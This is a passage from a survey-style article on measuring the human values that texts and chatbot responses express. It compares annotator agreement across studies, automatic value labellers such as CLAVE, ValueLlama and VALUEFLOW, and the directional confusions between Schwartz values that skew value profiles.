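Epstein and colleagues describe this figure as a lower bound on agreement. Most ratings are zero, so a one-point change can move a value past many others in the ranking, and the calculation leaves out pairs of raters who both see no values, even though they agree perfectly. But the figure can also overstate agreement, because if most people habitually rate caring high and dominance low, their ratings will correlate even when they disagree about what is distinctive in a particular post. Calculating kappa or alpha separately for each value would remove that kind of agreement.

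| Study | Texts | Labellers | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiesel and colleagues | 5,270 arguments | Three crowdworkers per argument | Yes or no for 54 values | α = 0.49 |
| Mirzakhmedova and colleagues | 4,780 arguments | Three crowdworkers per argument | Yes or no for 54 values | α = 0.41 |
| Scharfbillig and colleagues | 2,648 news articles and manifesto excerpts | Experts, usually two per text | Mark passages and name their values | α = 0.486 (19 values), 0.546 (ten) |
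| Milkova and Rudnev | VKontakte posts | Three crowdworkers or three experts per post | Any value or none | κ = 0.44 (crowd), 0.53 (experts) |
| Kostina and colleagues | 12 long interviews | Six experts | Most prominent values | α = 0.389 |
| Epstein and colleagues | 5,211 posts on X | Typically six people per post | Rate 19 values from 0 to 6 | ρ = 0.201, not chance-corrected |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | 1,000 short Russian texts | Two people per text | Choose one main value from ten | κ = 0.582 |

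### What raises and lowers agreement

These studies differ in too many ways for the table to show why one figure is higher than another. Some of them include comparisons in which fewer things differ.

Annotators agree slightly more when the list of values is shorter. When Scharfbillig and colleagues merged 19 values into ten, alpha rose by 0.06 with the same annotators and the same labels. Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of their annotators' disagreement to the difficulty of handling 54 values at once. But the experts who read VKontakte posts had two options and still reached only 0.53, so the length of the list can't be the main problem.

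Forced choice also makes agreement easier, because annotators no longer have to decide whether a value is present or how many to mark. The one study in the table that required a single main value has the highest kappa. But forced choice loses information. Two readers who both see security and tradition in a text, but disagree about which is more prominent, count as disagreeing completely. Forced choice also hides any disagreement about other values when readers choose the same main one. Scharfbillig and colleagues allowed several values per passage but encouraged annotators to find a dominant one in ambiguous cases. In one of their examples, a passage argues that looser licensing tests will bring in more qualified school-bus drivers and get children to school safely. One annotator labelled it as concern for others' welfare, a part of universalism, and another labelled it as security; a value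 vector could include both.

Longer texts contain evidence for more values, which may be one reason the interviews produced the lowest alpha. Kostina and colleagues also point out that interviewees often reveal their motives only indirectly. Very short texts may instead lack the context a reader needs to interpret them. None of these studies varied text length while keeping everything else the same.

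Training improves agreement less than one might expect. Scharfbillig and colleagues gave their annotators a detailed guide, flashcard exercises at four levels of difficulty, and a practice task in which everyone labelled the same political speech. The heads of the language teams then met weekly to settle hard cases, and added their decisions to the guide. Yet alpha stayed roughly stable within each language throughout the almost year-long campaign. For the ten values, it ranged from 0.367 in German to 0.696 in Greek, although all the teams had the same training. The Greek team may have had clearer texts, or its five members may have developed shared habits. Team size alone doesn't explain the spread, because the four Dutch annotators reached only 0.411.

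After the annotators had finished, more experienced experts, called curators, used the guide and earlier decisions to settle the remaining disagreements. The finished dataset therefore looks far more consistent than the alphas suggest. But Scharfbillig and colleagues don't report how often two curators would have made the same decision, and they acknowledge that curation may introduce its own bias. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues relied even more on one person's judgement, because a single expert among them reviewed 727 disputed arguments.

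### Approving a proposed label

Agreement is much higher when people check labels instead of choosing them. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to assign Schwartz's values to judgements about everyday situations, each with a short explanation. The model scored every value from 1 to 5, and values scoring at least 4 became labels. Ten psychologists then marked 3,000 of these labels as correct or wrong, and accepted 95%.

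The 95% figure is higher than those in the table largely because readers were asked whether a given label was correct, rather than to choose one themselves. Suppose a text fits security and tradition equally well, and readers who have to name its main value choose each one half the time. Two readers will then agree on only 50% of such texts. If a researcher shows the same readers the label "security" and asks whether it is correct, all of them may say yes. Readers may therefore approve a label as defensible even if they would not have chosen it themselves.

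This difference appears even when people don't see the proposed label. Chetvergov and colleagues compared two annotators' independent choices for each text with a label that two models had agreed on. At least one annotator matched the models' label on 95.0% of texts, but both matched it on only 61.1%.

Showing people the label anchors their judgment, which may also have raised the acceptance rates for FULCRA's labels. The psychologists saw only values that the model had assigned, so values it had missed could not lower the score. Each psychologist checked a separate tenth of the sample, so the study could not measure agreement between them. Parappan and Henao report a standard deviation of 0.3 among the ten, without giving a unit. If they mean percentage points, the psychologists' acceptance rates were surprisingly uniform, because chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about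 1.3 points between samples of 300 labels.

The check is useful for Parappan and Henao's purpose, which was only to confirm that the labels were reasonable. A stronger check would mix in some labels from neighbouring values or chosen at random. If reviewers also accepted most of those, a 95% acceptance rate would be weak evidence that the original labels were reasonable.

### Comparing models with the human spread

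Kostina and colleagues estimated how well a person could be expected to do by comparing each expert's top three values with the combined judgement of the other five. They ran the same kind of comparison for four open models, using eight combinations of prompt and transcript format. When both lists contain three values, the F1 score is simply the share that they have in common:

| Labeller | F1 (%) | Values in common, out of three |
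|---|---|---|
| Single expert | 58.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56.6 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1 | 1.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 50.3 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 24.9 | 0.7 |
| Three values chosen at random (calculated) | 30.0 | 0.9 |

The best model came close to a single expert, but the experts shared fewer than two of three values with their colleagues' combined list. With 12 interviews and standard deviations above 20 points, the differences among the top four rows could easily be due to chance. The models did worse at ranking the values. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, experts scored 52.0 and Qwen3 scored 37.1.

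All four models also chose security much more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the models may have detected something the experts overlooked, or may be biased towards security. Their data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

They then tested whether the models were uncertain about the same values as the experts. For each value, they compared how much a model's answers changed across prompts with how much the experts disagreed. The rank correlations between the two ranged from 0.31 to 0.46, so changing the prompt is a poor substitute for asking several people. DeepSeek's answers varied about as much overall as the experts' did, but often on different values.

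Milkova and Rudnev found an even larger gap between a model's consistency and its agreement with people. Three runs of GPT-3.5, an old model, agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.95, but the model's F1 score against the experts' majority label was 0.65, the same as the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers tended to miss values in posts about politics, pride in one's children and enjoyment of life, while GPT-3.5 mistakenly found values in advertisements and stock inspirational messages.

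On Epstein and colleagues' posts, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with individual raters' at 0.165, slightly below the 0.201 between two people. After they fine-tuned it on the average ratings of 600 posts on which people had agreed unusually well, its correlation rose to 0.294, higher than the 0.260 between one person and the average of that post's other raters. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar result on 4,503 of the same posts, where a model's ratings typically differed from the average rating by 1.45, compared with 1.74 for a single person's.

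A model can beat individual people in this way without any special insight into values. Suppose each rating is the sum of a part that all readers share and an independent part specific to one reader. If two readers correlate at r, a labeller that captured the shared part perfectly would correlate with each of them at √r. For r = 0.201 that is about 0.45, so a model can agree with a reader more closely than another reader does. The 0.45 figure is probably too high, because the same assumptions predict a correlation of about 0.33 between one reader and the average of five others, and Epstein and colleagues observed only 0.260. Still, a model that scores above the human figure may only have learned what the average reader thinks.

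### Disagreement as error or as a difference in reading

Averaging labels makes sense if disagreement is mostly error, and some of it clearly is. Kiesel and colleagues rejected 154 pieces of work because annotators had ignored the instructions, and found that other annotators confused values despite having descriptions of them. They combined the labels with MACE, a program that gives more weight to annotators it estimates to be trustworthy. Treating disagreement as error assumes that every text has a correct vector, and that more labellers or better training would bring researchers closer to it.

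Epstein and colleagues follow perspectivism, an approach that treats differences between annotators as information, and argue that many of these differences are not mistakes. One of their examples is a post pointing out that not every disability is visible. All raters agreed that it strongly expressed concern for others and did not express tradition, but they disagreed substantially about humility. Some presumably took it as a reminder to be humble when judging strangers. Neither reading is clearly a mistake that more training would correct.

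For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and both kinds of security, how strongly people held the value predicted whether they saw it in a post. When the researchers used each person's answers to 25 calibration questions to adjust the fine-tuned model's predictions for that person, the correlation rose from 0.294 to 0.334.

The modest gain from this adjustment shows that some of the disagreement is systematic, but most of the variation remains unexplained. The adjustment also can't distinguish a considered reading from a habit of marking one value generously. To separate errors from stable differences, researchers would need the same people to label the same posts again some weeks later, and count contradictions of their earlier labels as errors. If people repeated their labels, they probably read the post differently from others. Epstein and colleagues' comparison doesn't include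 such a retest.

Scharfbillig and colleagues found only weak and unsystematic links between annotators' own values and the labels they chose. Expert training may have reduced the influence of the annotators' values, or 66 annotators across nine languages may have been too few to detect it. The researchers describe disagreement as partly a sign of "interpretive complexity", but their curators settled on one reading.

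How a value vector should be used depends on why readers disagree. If three readers rate humility at 6 and three rate it at 0, the average is 3, a rating none of them gave. That average is a sensible estimate if the readers were guessing at one right answer, but it is misleading if they really interpret the post differently. When they do, a researcher should report the spread of labels or a separate vector for each group of readers. Parappan and Henao take the second approach for other subjective judgements, training a model to make separate predictions for groups of annotations that share a value perspective.

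As a compromise, Milkova and Rudnev treat expert labels as an uncertain benchmark and train their classifier on soft labels, which record how strongly a language model's repeated judgements agreed on a value. But these labels capture variation in the model's answers, which the interview study suggests matches human disagreement only loosely.

When a researcher builds a value profile by averaging thousands of responses, random labelling errors in both directions tend to cancel, but stable differences between readers remain. If half of all readers see benevolence in a chatbot's polite help and the other half see conformity, labelling more responses won't settle which value belongs in the profile. The result will depend on which readers the researcher hired, or whose labels the automatic labeller was trained on.

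### From human writing to model responses

People wrote most of the texts in these studies, and chatbots write differently. An argument or a manifesto tries to persuade, so its values are often easy to identify. A chatbot may list considerations on both sides, add a standard warning, or refuse in one sentence. These patterns could make labelling harder, because the text mentions many values without clearly favouring any, or easier, because the same phrases recur. Researchers therefore have to measure agreement again on model responses rather than rely on figures from human writing. The moderate agreement in *STONIC* is within the range for human texts, but it covers only whether a value is present.

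Most of these studies also didn't label stance, meaning whether a text supports or opposes a value. Scharfbillig and colleagues came closest, by asking whether the text presents a value as attained or constrained. But a politician who warns that a policy threatens public safety presents security as constrained while supporting it. FULCRA's coding would give that warning +1 for security, so a researcher can't convert one kind of label into the other.

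## Automatic labellers and their accuracy against human labels

Researchers who want to label thousands of responses automatically usually either prompt a large general-purpose model or fine-tune a smaller one on labels from human annotators. The large model handles unfamiliar wording well, but it applies the meanings of words like "security" and "benevolence" that it learned in its own training, which may differ from the annotators' meanings. The smaller model learns how the annotators use these words but makes more mistakes on texts unlike its training examples.

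### Prompted and fine-tuned labellers

A prompted labeller can be very simple and need no human labels to get started. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) uses a prompt that describes GPT-4o-mini as an expert in Schwartz's theory, names one value, and requests one of five grades from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns". *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses a prompt that covers 19 values at once and grades the relevance of each as 0, 0.5 or 1.

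The choice of model can greatly affect the labels. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) used a standard prompt to have GPT-4o and Gemini mark which of Schwartz's ten values appeared in the morals that people had written for stories. GPT-4o assigned none of the ten values to 35.9% of the morals, while Gemini assigned none to only 4.8%. Because the texts and values were the same, the gap comes from how readily each model assigns a value. Both models assigned no value much less often to morals written by language models (2.6% and 0.1% respectively). A comparison between two groups of texts may therefore hold with a different labeller even when the absolute rates change.

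Fine-tuning is the more established design for labelling human writing. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) describes fine-tuned encoders, such as the DeBERTa model behind FULCRA's evaluator, as typical of modern value detection. They do well when they have plenty of suitable training data. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) compared a classifier fine-tuned on about 45,000 sentences with Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model that was given a prompt but no labelled examples. The paper calls this asymmetry intentional. On new sentences from the same domain, the classifier's F1 score averaged 0.29 across the values, and Qwen's averaged 0.24 with each of two prompts. Both scores are low, which is consistent with the difficulty people have with the task.

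### How CLAVE combines the two designs

Yao, Yi and Xie, who had all worked on FULCRA, combined a large and a small model in *CLAVE* (2024) to try to get the advantages of both. The large model turns each response into short general descriptions, called value concepts, and the small model, trained on human labels, judges the concepts.

They illustrate this with two harmful answers. One explains how to break into a house at night by looking for unlocked doors or breaking a basement window. The other explains how to keep a hostage trapped by blocking the entrance and barricading the windows. The similarity between the two texts is only 0.4, but both yield the concept "Providing steps to commit illegal activities". A small model that has learned how annotators label this concept can label both answers, even if its training examples included only the burglary answer.

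CLAVE works through five steps, separately for each value:

1. **Clustering.** A program converts the labelled samples into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and sorts them into groups.
2. **Extracting concepts.** GPT-4 reads four samples from the same group, along with their human labels, and lists the features that explain the labels. The prompt asks for general features that each describe one characteristic.
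3. **Merging.** Different batches produce near-duplicates, so the program clusters the concepts as well and keeps the most central one from each cluster.
4. **Matching.** GPT-4 extracts concepts from a new response, and the program looks up the closest stored ones. If no stored concept reaches a similarity of 0.7, the system uses the new concept as it stands.
5. **Classification.** A small model, such as Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B, receives the definition of the value and the concepts. It chooses the most probable of three labels: adhere, oppose or unrelated.

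The labels correspond to +1, −1 and 0 in FULCRA's coding, so ten runs produce a value vector.

The paper is inconsistent about the last step. In its equations, the small model receives the response as well as the concepts, but the prompt in the appendix contains only the definition and the concepts. If the prompt is accurate, the small model cannot detect anything that GPT-4 left out. For example, if a response warns against burglary and then explains how to commit it, the concepts passed to the small model might include only the warning.

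Concepts make more texts resemble the small model's training data, but accuracy still depends on whether a response matches a stored concept. Yao, Yi and Xie found that accuracy was significantly higher on responses that did than on responses that needed a new concept.

### The ValEval benchmark

To compare labellers, the same researchers built ValEval, a collection of just over 13,000 combinations of a text, a value and a human label. It covers 14 social risks such as hate speech and financial crime, Schwartz's ten values, and the five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) of another psychological theory. Each system has training data and three tests:

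- The original test has 1,000 samples from the same source as the training data, which for Schwartz's values is FULCRA.
- The perturbed test contains samples that another model, Mistral-Large, rewrote. Some rewrites change the wording and keep the label, and others make a small change that reverses it.
- The out-of-domain test comes from a different dataset. For Schwartz's values this is Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful questions with model responses.

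Three annotators with a background in psychology or a related field labelled every sample, and the majority label was used. Their average agreement was 87.7% for social risks, 85.0% for Schwartz's values and 72.6% for moral foundations. These figures include chance agreement. If the annotators used the three labels equally often for Schwartz's values, 85.0% would give a kappa of about 0.78, which is higher than people usually reach on human writing. The annotators had an easier task, because each question covered only one named value.

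The table shows accuracy in per cent for two of the three systems. Social risks have two possible labels and Schwartz's values have three.

| Labeller | Risks, original | Risks, perturbed | Risks, out-of-domain | Schwartz, original | Schwartz, perturbed | Schwartz, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 84.9 | 81.2 | 89.6 | 53.8 | 68.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 83.6 | 68.6 | 22.4 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 77.7 |
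| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 88.6 | 76.5 | 53.5 | 76.3 | 70.9 | 76.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned | 88.3 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 78.0 | 70.6 | 83.3 |
| FULCRA evaluator | – | – | – | 72.4 | 61.7 | 77.7 |
| CLAVE with Llama | 85.0 | 78.8 | 85.4 | 69.9 | 82.1 | 83.7 |
| CLAVE with Mistral | 88.4 | 84.0 | 88.7 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 82.5 |
| Three crowdworkers | 86.0 | 86.0 | 89.2 | 60.2 | 68.7 | 88.9 |

The trade-off is clearest for social risks. GPT-4 stays above 80% on all three tests, while the fine-tuned Llama falls from 83.6% to 22.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two labels. Kaleido, a model that other researchers trained on a broad set of values, rights and duties, also scores 22.4% on that test. The most likely explanation is that both models gave every sample the same label, which was usually wrong.

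On Schwartz's values, GPT-4 matched only 53.8% of the labels in the original test. It matched between 52.8% and 55.5% when the single prompt included worked examples, step-by-step reasoning or a revised definition. In one case, a model refused to help a user who planned to kill many people. GPT-4 labelled the response correctly for the risk of violence but incorrectly for security.

GPT-4's lower score may not mean that it misunderstands Schwartz's theory. The majority vote of three crowdworkers who followed the same guidelines as the annotators matched only 60.2% of the labels. The annotators seem to have read these responses in a way that others wouldn't derive from the definitions, and the fine-tuned models learned that reading from examples. A labeller that scores 75% reproduces these annotators' readings, but it is more accurate than GPT-4 only if those readings are right.

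The FULCRA evaluator's 72.4% is also puzzling, because it beats GPT-4 by almost 19 points despite being trained mostly on GPT-4's labels. This may be because FULCRA's prompts were much more detailed than the plain prompt in this test, and people corrected some of the labels. The new annotators may also have seen FULCRA's labels while they worked. The paper says they labelled or relabelled all the samples, but not what they could see.

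The Schwartz columns are a poor measure of robustness, because the tests differ in difficulty. GPT-4 and the crowdworkers both did better on the perturbed and out-of-domain tests than on the original one. The mix of labels probably differs too. ChatEval, a method in which several copies of a model discuss the answer, scored 16.5% on the original test, about half of what random guessing would achieve, and 82.4% on the out-of-domain test. Two other prompting methods got the same out-of-domain score, as they would if all three had mostly given the same common label. If a constant answer scores about 82% on that test, CLAVE's 82.5% and 83.7% are little better than giving that answer every time. Chance-corrected scores or label frequencies would show whether this is the case, but the paper reports only accuracy.

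CLAVE's benefit also depends on the small model inside it. On the perturbed Schwartz test, CLAVE scores 23 points higher with Llama than Llama fine-tuned alone, but only four points higher with Mistral than Mistral fine-tuned alone. On the original test, the Mistral version scores one point lower. CLAVE's lead over fine-tuning alone was larger when the researchers cut the training data to 10 or 20 samples, so it is most useful when human labels are scarce. Training and running CLAVE on one value system cost about $50, compared with $90 for fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo.

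The two versions of CLAVE scored 34.5% and 35.3% on the out-of-domain test for moral foundations, barely above the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels. Crowdworkers scored only 49.3%, so the labels themselves may be part of the problem.

### Scoring newer models with CLAVE

*Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website that uses CLAVE to compare models. The published version covers 33 models and 27 dimensions, including Schwartz's ten values and the five moral foundations. For each value, a generator writes questions, the models answer them, and CLAVE labels the answers. A model's score is its average label over questions and answers.

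The generator favours questions on which the models' values appear to differ most. The researchers wanted this because older, fixed questions had given very different models almost the same scores. But the generator relies on CLAVE's labels to find these differences. If CLAVE labels answers to some kind of question erratically, models will seem to differ on it, and the generator will tend to produce more like it. The platform also renews its questions when developers release or update models, so scores from different dates may be based on different questions.

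The evidence for the platform doesn't include a test of CLAVE on the newer models' responses. Fifteen people rated the website as useful and informative, but their ratings are little evidence that the labels are accurate. The researchers also give an example about teaching methods. In it, o3-mini, which the platform had scored high on self-direction and stimulation, recommended learning through experience, while DeepSeek-R1, which had a higher score on conformity, favoured structured lessons. A single example that the researchers picked themselves can't validate the accuracy of the results, though they say such cases do.

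CLAVE's published accuracy comes from ValEval, where most of the responses answer hostile questions and come from much older models. These responses are very different from a reasoning model's long answer about how to run a classroom. For moral foundations, CLAVE barely beat guessing in the closest published test on unfamiliar material.

According to undated findings on the Value Compass Benchmarks website, models score highest on universalism, benevolence, security and self-direction, and lowest on stimulation, hedonism and power. Surveys of people usually find a similar order. The website suggests that the models absorbed common human values from their training data. The questions may also contribute, since careful advice on almost any problem tends to mention safety and other people's welfare. One explanation on the website for why some models have flatter profiles is that their responses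 contain fewer signs of any value. If so, a low score may reflect a neutral writing style. The newest models in these findings are o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and the Gemini 2.0 family, so the rankings are out of date.

### ValueLlama

CLAVE needs labelled samples for every value it covers. To build a labeller that could handle any value, including ones absent from its training data, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on two datasets that link short texts to hundreds of values. The resulting model, ValueLlama, takes the name of the value as part of its input, so a researcher can ask about "universalism" or about a value that no theory lists.

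ValueLlama classifies both relevance and stance. The researchers calculate each score by subtracting its probability for "oppose" from its probability for "support", and they assign a score only if the probability of relevance is above 0.5.

Suppose ValueLlama gives a sentence a 0.51 probability of being relevant to security, with stance probabilities of 0.90 for support, 0.05 for oppose and 0.05 for neutral. The sentence scores 0.85. If the relevance probability were 0.49, it would get no score. A small change in wording can therefore add a strong score to an average or remove it, even though the relevance probability barely changes.

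Ye and colleagues tested ValueLlama on 200 items linked to 50 values that it had not seen in training:

| Labeller | Relevance accuracy (%) | Stance accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kaleido | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.8 | 87.5 |
| ValueLlama | 90.0 | 91.5 |

ValueLlama, with 8 billion parameters, did better than GPT-4 Turbo on unseen values, which suggests that a fine-tuned labeller need not be limited to a fixed list. The stance result is weaker than it looks, though. Of the 200 items, 146 support their value, so a labeller that always answered "support" would score 73%. ValueLlama's lead over GPT-4 Turbo is eight items, which could easily be due to chance.

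More importantly, the items came from psychological questionnaires, not from model responses. Each questionnaire item is a standalone sentence written to express one value clearly. ValueLlama had also been trained on other items from the same collection, so its training data included this style of item, though not the values being tested.

Before ValueLlama can label a chatbot's response, GPT-3.5 Turbo breaks the text into short statements that each express a view, such as a belief that everyone deserves equal rights. Trained annotators judged that over 85% of these statements met the researchers' criteria. If 85% of statements are sound and mistakes at the three stages are independent, about 70% would come through with the right relevance and stance (0.85 × 0.90 × 0.915). The item test doesn't measure accuracy on model responses, so the true figure could be higher or lower, and the profiles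 that researchers build with ValueLlama need their own validation.

### Labellers from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has improved prompted labellers, partly by changing how many values the prompt asks about. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared asking about one moral foundation per prompt with asking about all of them in a single prompt. On Reddit comments, the combined prompt raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. Adding definitions, examples or a request for reasoning brought no significant further gain.

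A follow-up test of why the combined prompt improved labelling used separate prompts again, but included the labels the model had given the other foundations. Most of the improvement returned, so the model seems to label one foundation better when it can take the others into account. A fine-tuned model still did better than the combined prompt on the kinds of text it had been trained on, but worse on new kinds. For Schwartz's values, the combined prompt matched or beat fine-tuned models in tests that included the ValEval data.

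These results weaken CLAVE's case against large models, since GPT-4's plain prompt in ValEval asked about one value at a time. Some of what looked like a fixed misunderstanding of Schwartz's theory may have come from the prompt. But asking about several values at once has a disadvantage for psychometric work, because a model that has just marked conformity may also mark tradition on the grounds that the two usually go together. The labels will then show the expected relations between values even if the texts don't.

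*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini to detect which values are present, then the larger GPT-4.1 to score the stance towards them. Kappa between these labels and human ones was 0.62 on 160 pieces of model output, including reasoning steps. This is more informative than ValEval's accuracies because it corrects for chance and covers ordinary model output. But the sample was small and came entirely from GPT-4o-mini, and the two human annotators chose each label together, so there is no measure of how well they would have agreed independently.

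*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) checked a classifier that tags values in answers to clinical cases. Two reviewers, working independently, each accepted the tags on about 85.5% of 1,119 sentences. They agreed with each other on 92.7% of the sentences, which gives a kappa of about 0.71 after correcting for chance. They did not look for missing tags. The tags they rejected show that the classifier sometimes attached values to routine follow-up plans, prognoses and plain clinical facts. Averaging doesn't cancel these errors, because they all add values that aren't there. Confusions between one value and another can be just as systematic.

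Some recent studies check a labeller without human labels. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses GPT-4o to score responses from ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro, on how closely each response matches a value and how far it endorses that value. GPT-4o's match scores correlated at 0.874 with the models' self-ratings on a questionnaire. Both measures come from language models, so the correlation shows only that they are consistent with each other, and people might read the same responses differently.

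The largest design change is to replace ratings with rankings. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) found that models disagree widely when they rate how strongly a text supports a value on a scale from −10 to +10, but agree more about which of two texts supports it more. Their labeller therefore compares a response with five anchor texts whose known scores are spread across the scale. A judge model, Gemma-3-27B, ranks the six texts from most supportive to most opposing, then repeats the ranking twice with new anchors.

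A statistical model called Plackett–Luce converts the rankings into a score. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the chance of picking a text first grows with its intensity θ. For a response and a single anchor, the chance that the response ranks higher is

P = exp(θ_response) / (exp(θ_response) + exp(θ_anchor)).

If the response beats the anchor half the time, the two have the same intensity. If it nearly always wins, its intensity is higher, and comparisons with stronger anchors show how much higher.

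| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance between models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Texts on which models give opposite signs | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt is paraphrased | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Same sign as human labels | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Same order as human labels for pairs of texts | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Ranking made the labels much more consistent and somewhat more accurate, but models still disagreed in 29% of cases about whether a text supports or opposes a value. The human labels come from ValueNet, which consists of short scenarios about people, so the accuracy figures again don't cover chatbot responses. In a separate study with 25 people, the scores of the anchor texts differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 points for direct ratings by four models.

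Kim and colleagues estimate the scale for each value separately, and warn that scores for different values are not comparable. A response with +6 on security and +4 on tradition doesn't necessarily support security more strongly than tradition. A researcher can use these scores to compare two models on security, but needs other evidence to say that either model puts security above tradition.

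## Which values the labellers confuse

Accuracy counts all wrong labels equally, but their effect on a value profile depends on which value the labeller mistakes for which. If a labeller often mistakes security for tradition and rarely does the reverse, the profile will show too much tradition and too little security, and averaging more responses will not correct this.

When a labeller confuses two values, the errors cancel only if it mislabels the same number of responses in each direction. Equal error rates don't guarantee this. Suppose 300 responses support security, 100 support tradition, and the labeller swaps 10% of each. Security loses 30 and gains 10, so the counts become 280 and 120. Confusion at equal rates therefore makes a profile flatter than it should be.

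### A test on 1,000 Russian texts

Chetvergov and colleagues designed a test to measure these directions, starting from about 70,000 short Russian texts. Most were messages on sensitive topics or messages that an earlier project had classed as inappropriate. ValueLlama, the fine-tuned labeller, chose a main value for the texts. GPT-4.1-mini independently labelled 43,165 of them and could also answer that a text expressed no value. The two models agreed on 14,516, or about a third. For each of the ten values, the researchers kept the 100 agreed texts with the highest scores, taking at most 60 from any one source. Two people each chose a main value for these 1,000 texts, with a kappa of 0.582.

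The researchers gave the texts to 21 models with a prompt that listed the names of the ten values, without definitions, and asked for the three best matches in order. One model often failed to return a usable answer, so the error analysis covers the other 20. These 20 models put the right value first in 68.3% of cases and among their top three in 89.2%. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, put it first in 85.9%.

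"Right" here means matching the label on which ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini agreed. Individual people chose that label 78.1% of the time, less often than Gemma, the best model. This doesn't show that Gemma identifies values better than people do, because the reference labels came from two other language models, and Gemma may label text in similar ways.

The selection of texts probably makes the task look easier than it is. Two-thirds of the candidates were dropped because the labellers disagreed on them, and other labellers would likely fail on those texts too. The selection was also stricter for some values than others. The 100 hedonism texts came from 2,749 candidates the labellers agreed on, and the 100 benevolence texts from only 425, so the hedonism texts may be unusually clear. The models might have done better, though, with a prompt that included definitions.

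### Separating confusion from habit

If a model overuses one label, a count of its wrong labels can make it seem to confuse that value with others. Suppose a model makes 300 errors, and in 90 of them the wrong label is benevolence. If 50 of the 300 errors are on universalism texts, about 15 of those (50 × 90/300) would be labelled benevolence even if the model had no particular tendency to confuse the two values. Only a count well above 15 suggests such a tendency.

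Chetvergov and colleagues built their baseline on this principle. For each model, they shuffled the wrong labels 10,000 times among the texts it had mislabelled. Each shuffle kept the number of errors on each true value and the number of times the model had wrongly used each label. The baseline predicted that 24.4% of errors would fall on a neighbour of the right value on Schwartz's circle, but 50.9% did. Opposite values accounted for 6.4% of errors, compared with an expected 10.8%.

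When a model wrongly chose a neighbouring value, the right value was ranked second or third 87.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for other errors. Many mistakes therefore come from ranking two plausible values in the wrong order. A labeller that can mark several values would avoid some of these mistakes, though it would still have to decide how many to mark.

Eight confusions in a particular direction exceeded the baseline consistently across models. The researchers also read 62 texts on which at least half of the models made the same common mistake, to find out what might have caused it. Four of the confusions illustrate the range:

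| Value in the text | Wrong label | Rate (%) | Reverse rate (%) | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5 | 2.9 | Concern for everyone becomes care for particular people |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2 | 14.5 | Signs of pleasure outweigh novelty |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5 | 1.9 | The safety a rule brings replaces obedience to the rule |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7 | 2.3 | An inherited practice becomes mere obedience |

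Models mistake stimulation for hedonism and hedonism for stimulation, so these errors largely cancel out in a balanced set. The other three confusions almost always run in one direction. For example, models labelled a demand that everyone should have access to something as kindness towards the people who would benefit, but rarely made the opposite mistake. Across all texts, they chose universalism in only 5.8% of their answers, although it was correct in 10%.

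All eight confusions also appeared in the 611 texts for which both people had independently chosen the reference label, and accuracy on those texts was only slightly higher, at 70.6%. Errors in the reference labels, such as marking texts about benevolence as universalism, therefore probably don't explain the confusions.

### From single values to groups

Suppose a labeller reads 100 universalism texts and 100 benevolence texts, and its only errors are the first confusion in the table and its reverse. It labels 29.5 of the universalism texts as benevolence and 2.9 of the benevolence texts as universalism, so the totals are 73.4 for universalism and 126.6 for benevolence. Benevolence therefore ranks far above universalism in the profile, although the texts express the two values equally often. Both values belong to the self-transcendence group, so its total is still 200.

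Reporting the four higher-order groups instead of the ten values removes confusions within a group, but not those between groups. In the Russian test, the models put 82.0% of texts in the right group, yet more than half of their wrong labels crossed a group boundary. For example, models often confuse security with power, a neighbouring value in a different group, by reading protective control as a wish to dominate. They also read achievement as self-direction, which moves a text from self-enhancement to openness to change. Overall, openness to change gained 4.91 percentage points, while conservation lost 3.00 and self-transcendence lost 1.78. Self-enhancement changed little (−0.14), though it both gained and lost texts.

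Milkova and Rudnev found a similar shift in ordinary Russian social-media posts, which nobody had selected for clarity. They compared GPT-4's labels with those of three experts and counted the posts where the two sets of labels had no value group in common. GPT-4 assigned openness to change to 9.9% of the posts that experts labelled as conservation, and to 10% of those they labelled as self-transcendence. The reverse errors each affected less than 2% of posts. For instance, experts treated a wish to be healthy as a concern for security, while GPT-4 seemed to treat it as self-improvement. GPT-4 also tended to treat posts about enduring a crisis as posts about personal growth.

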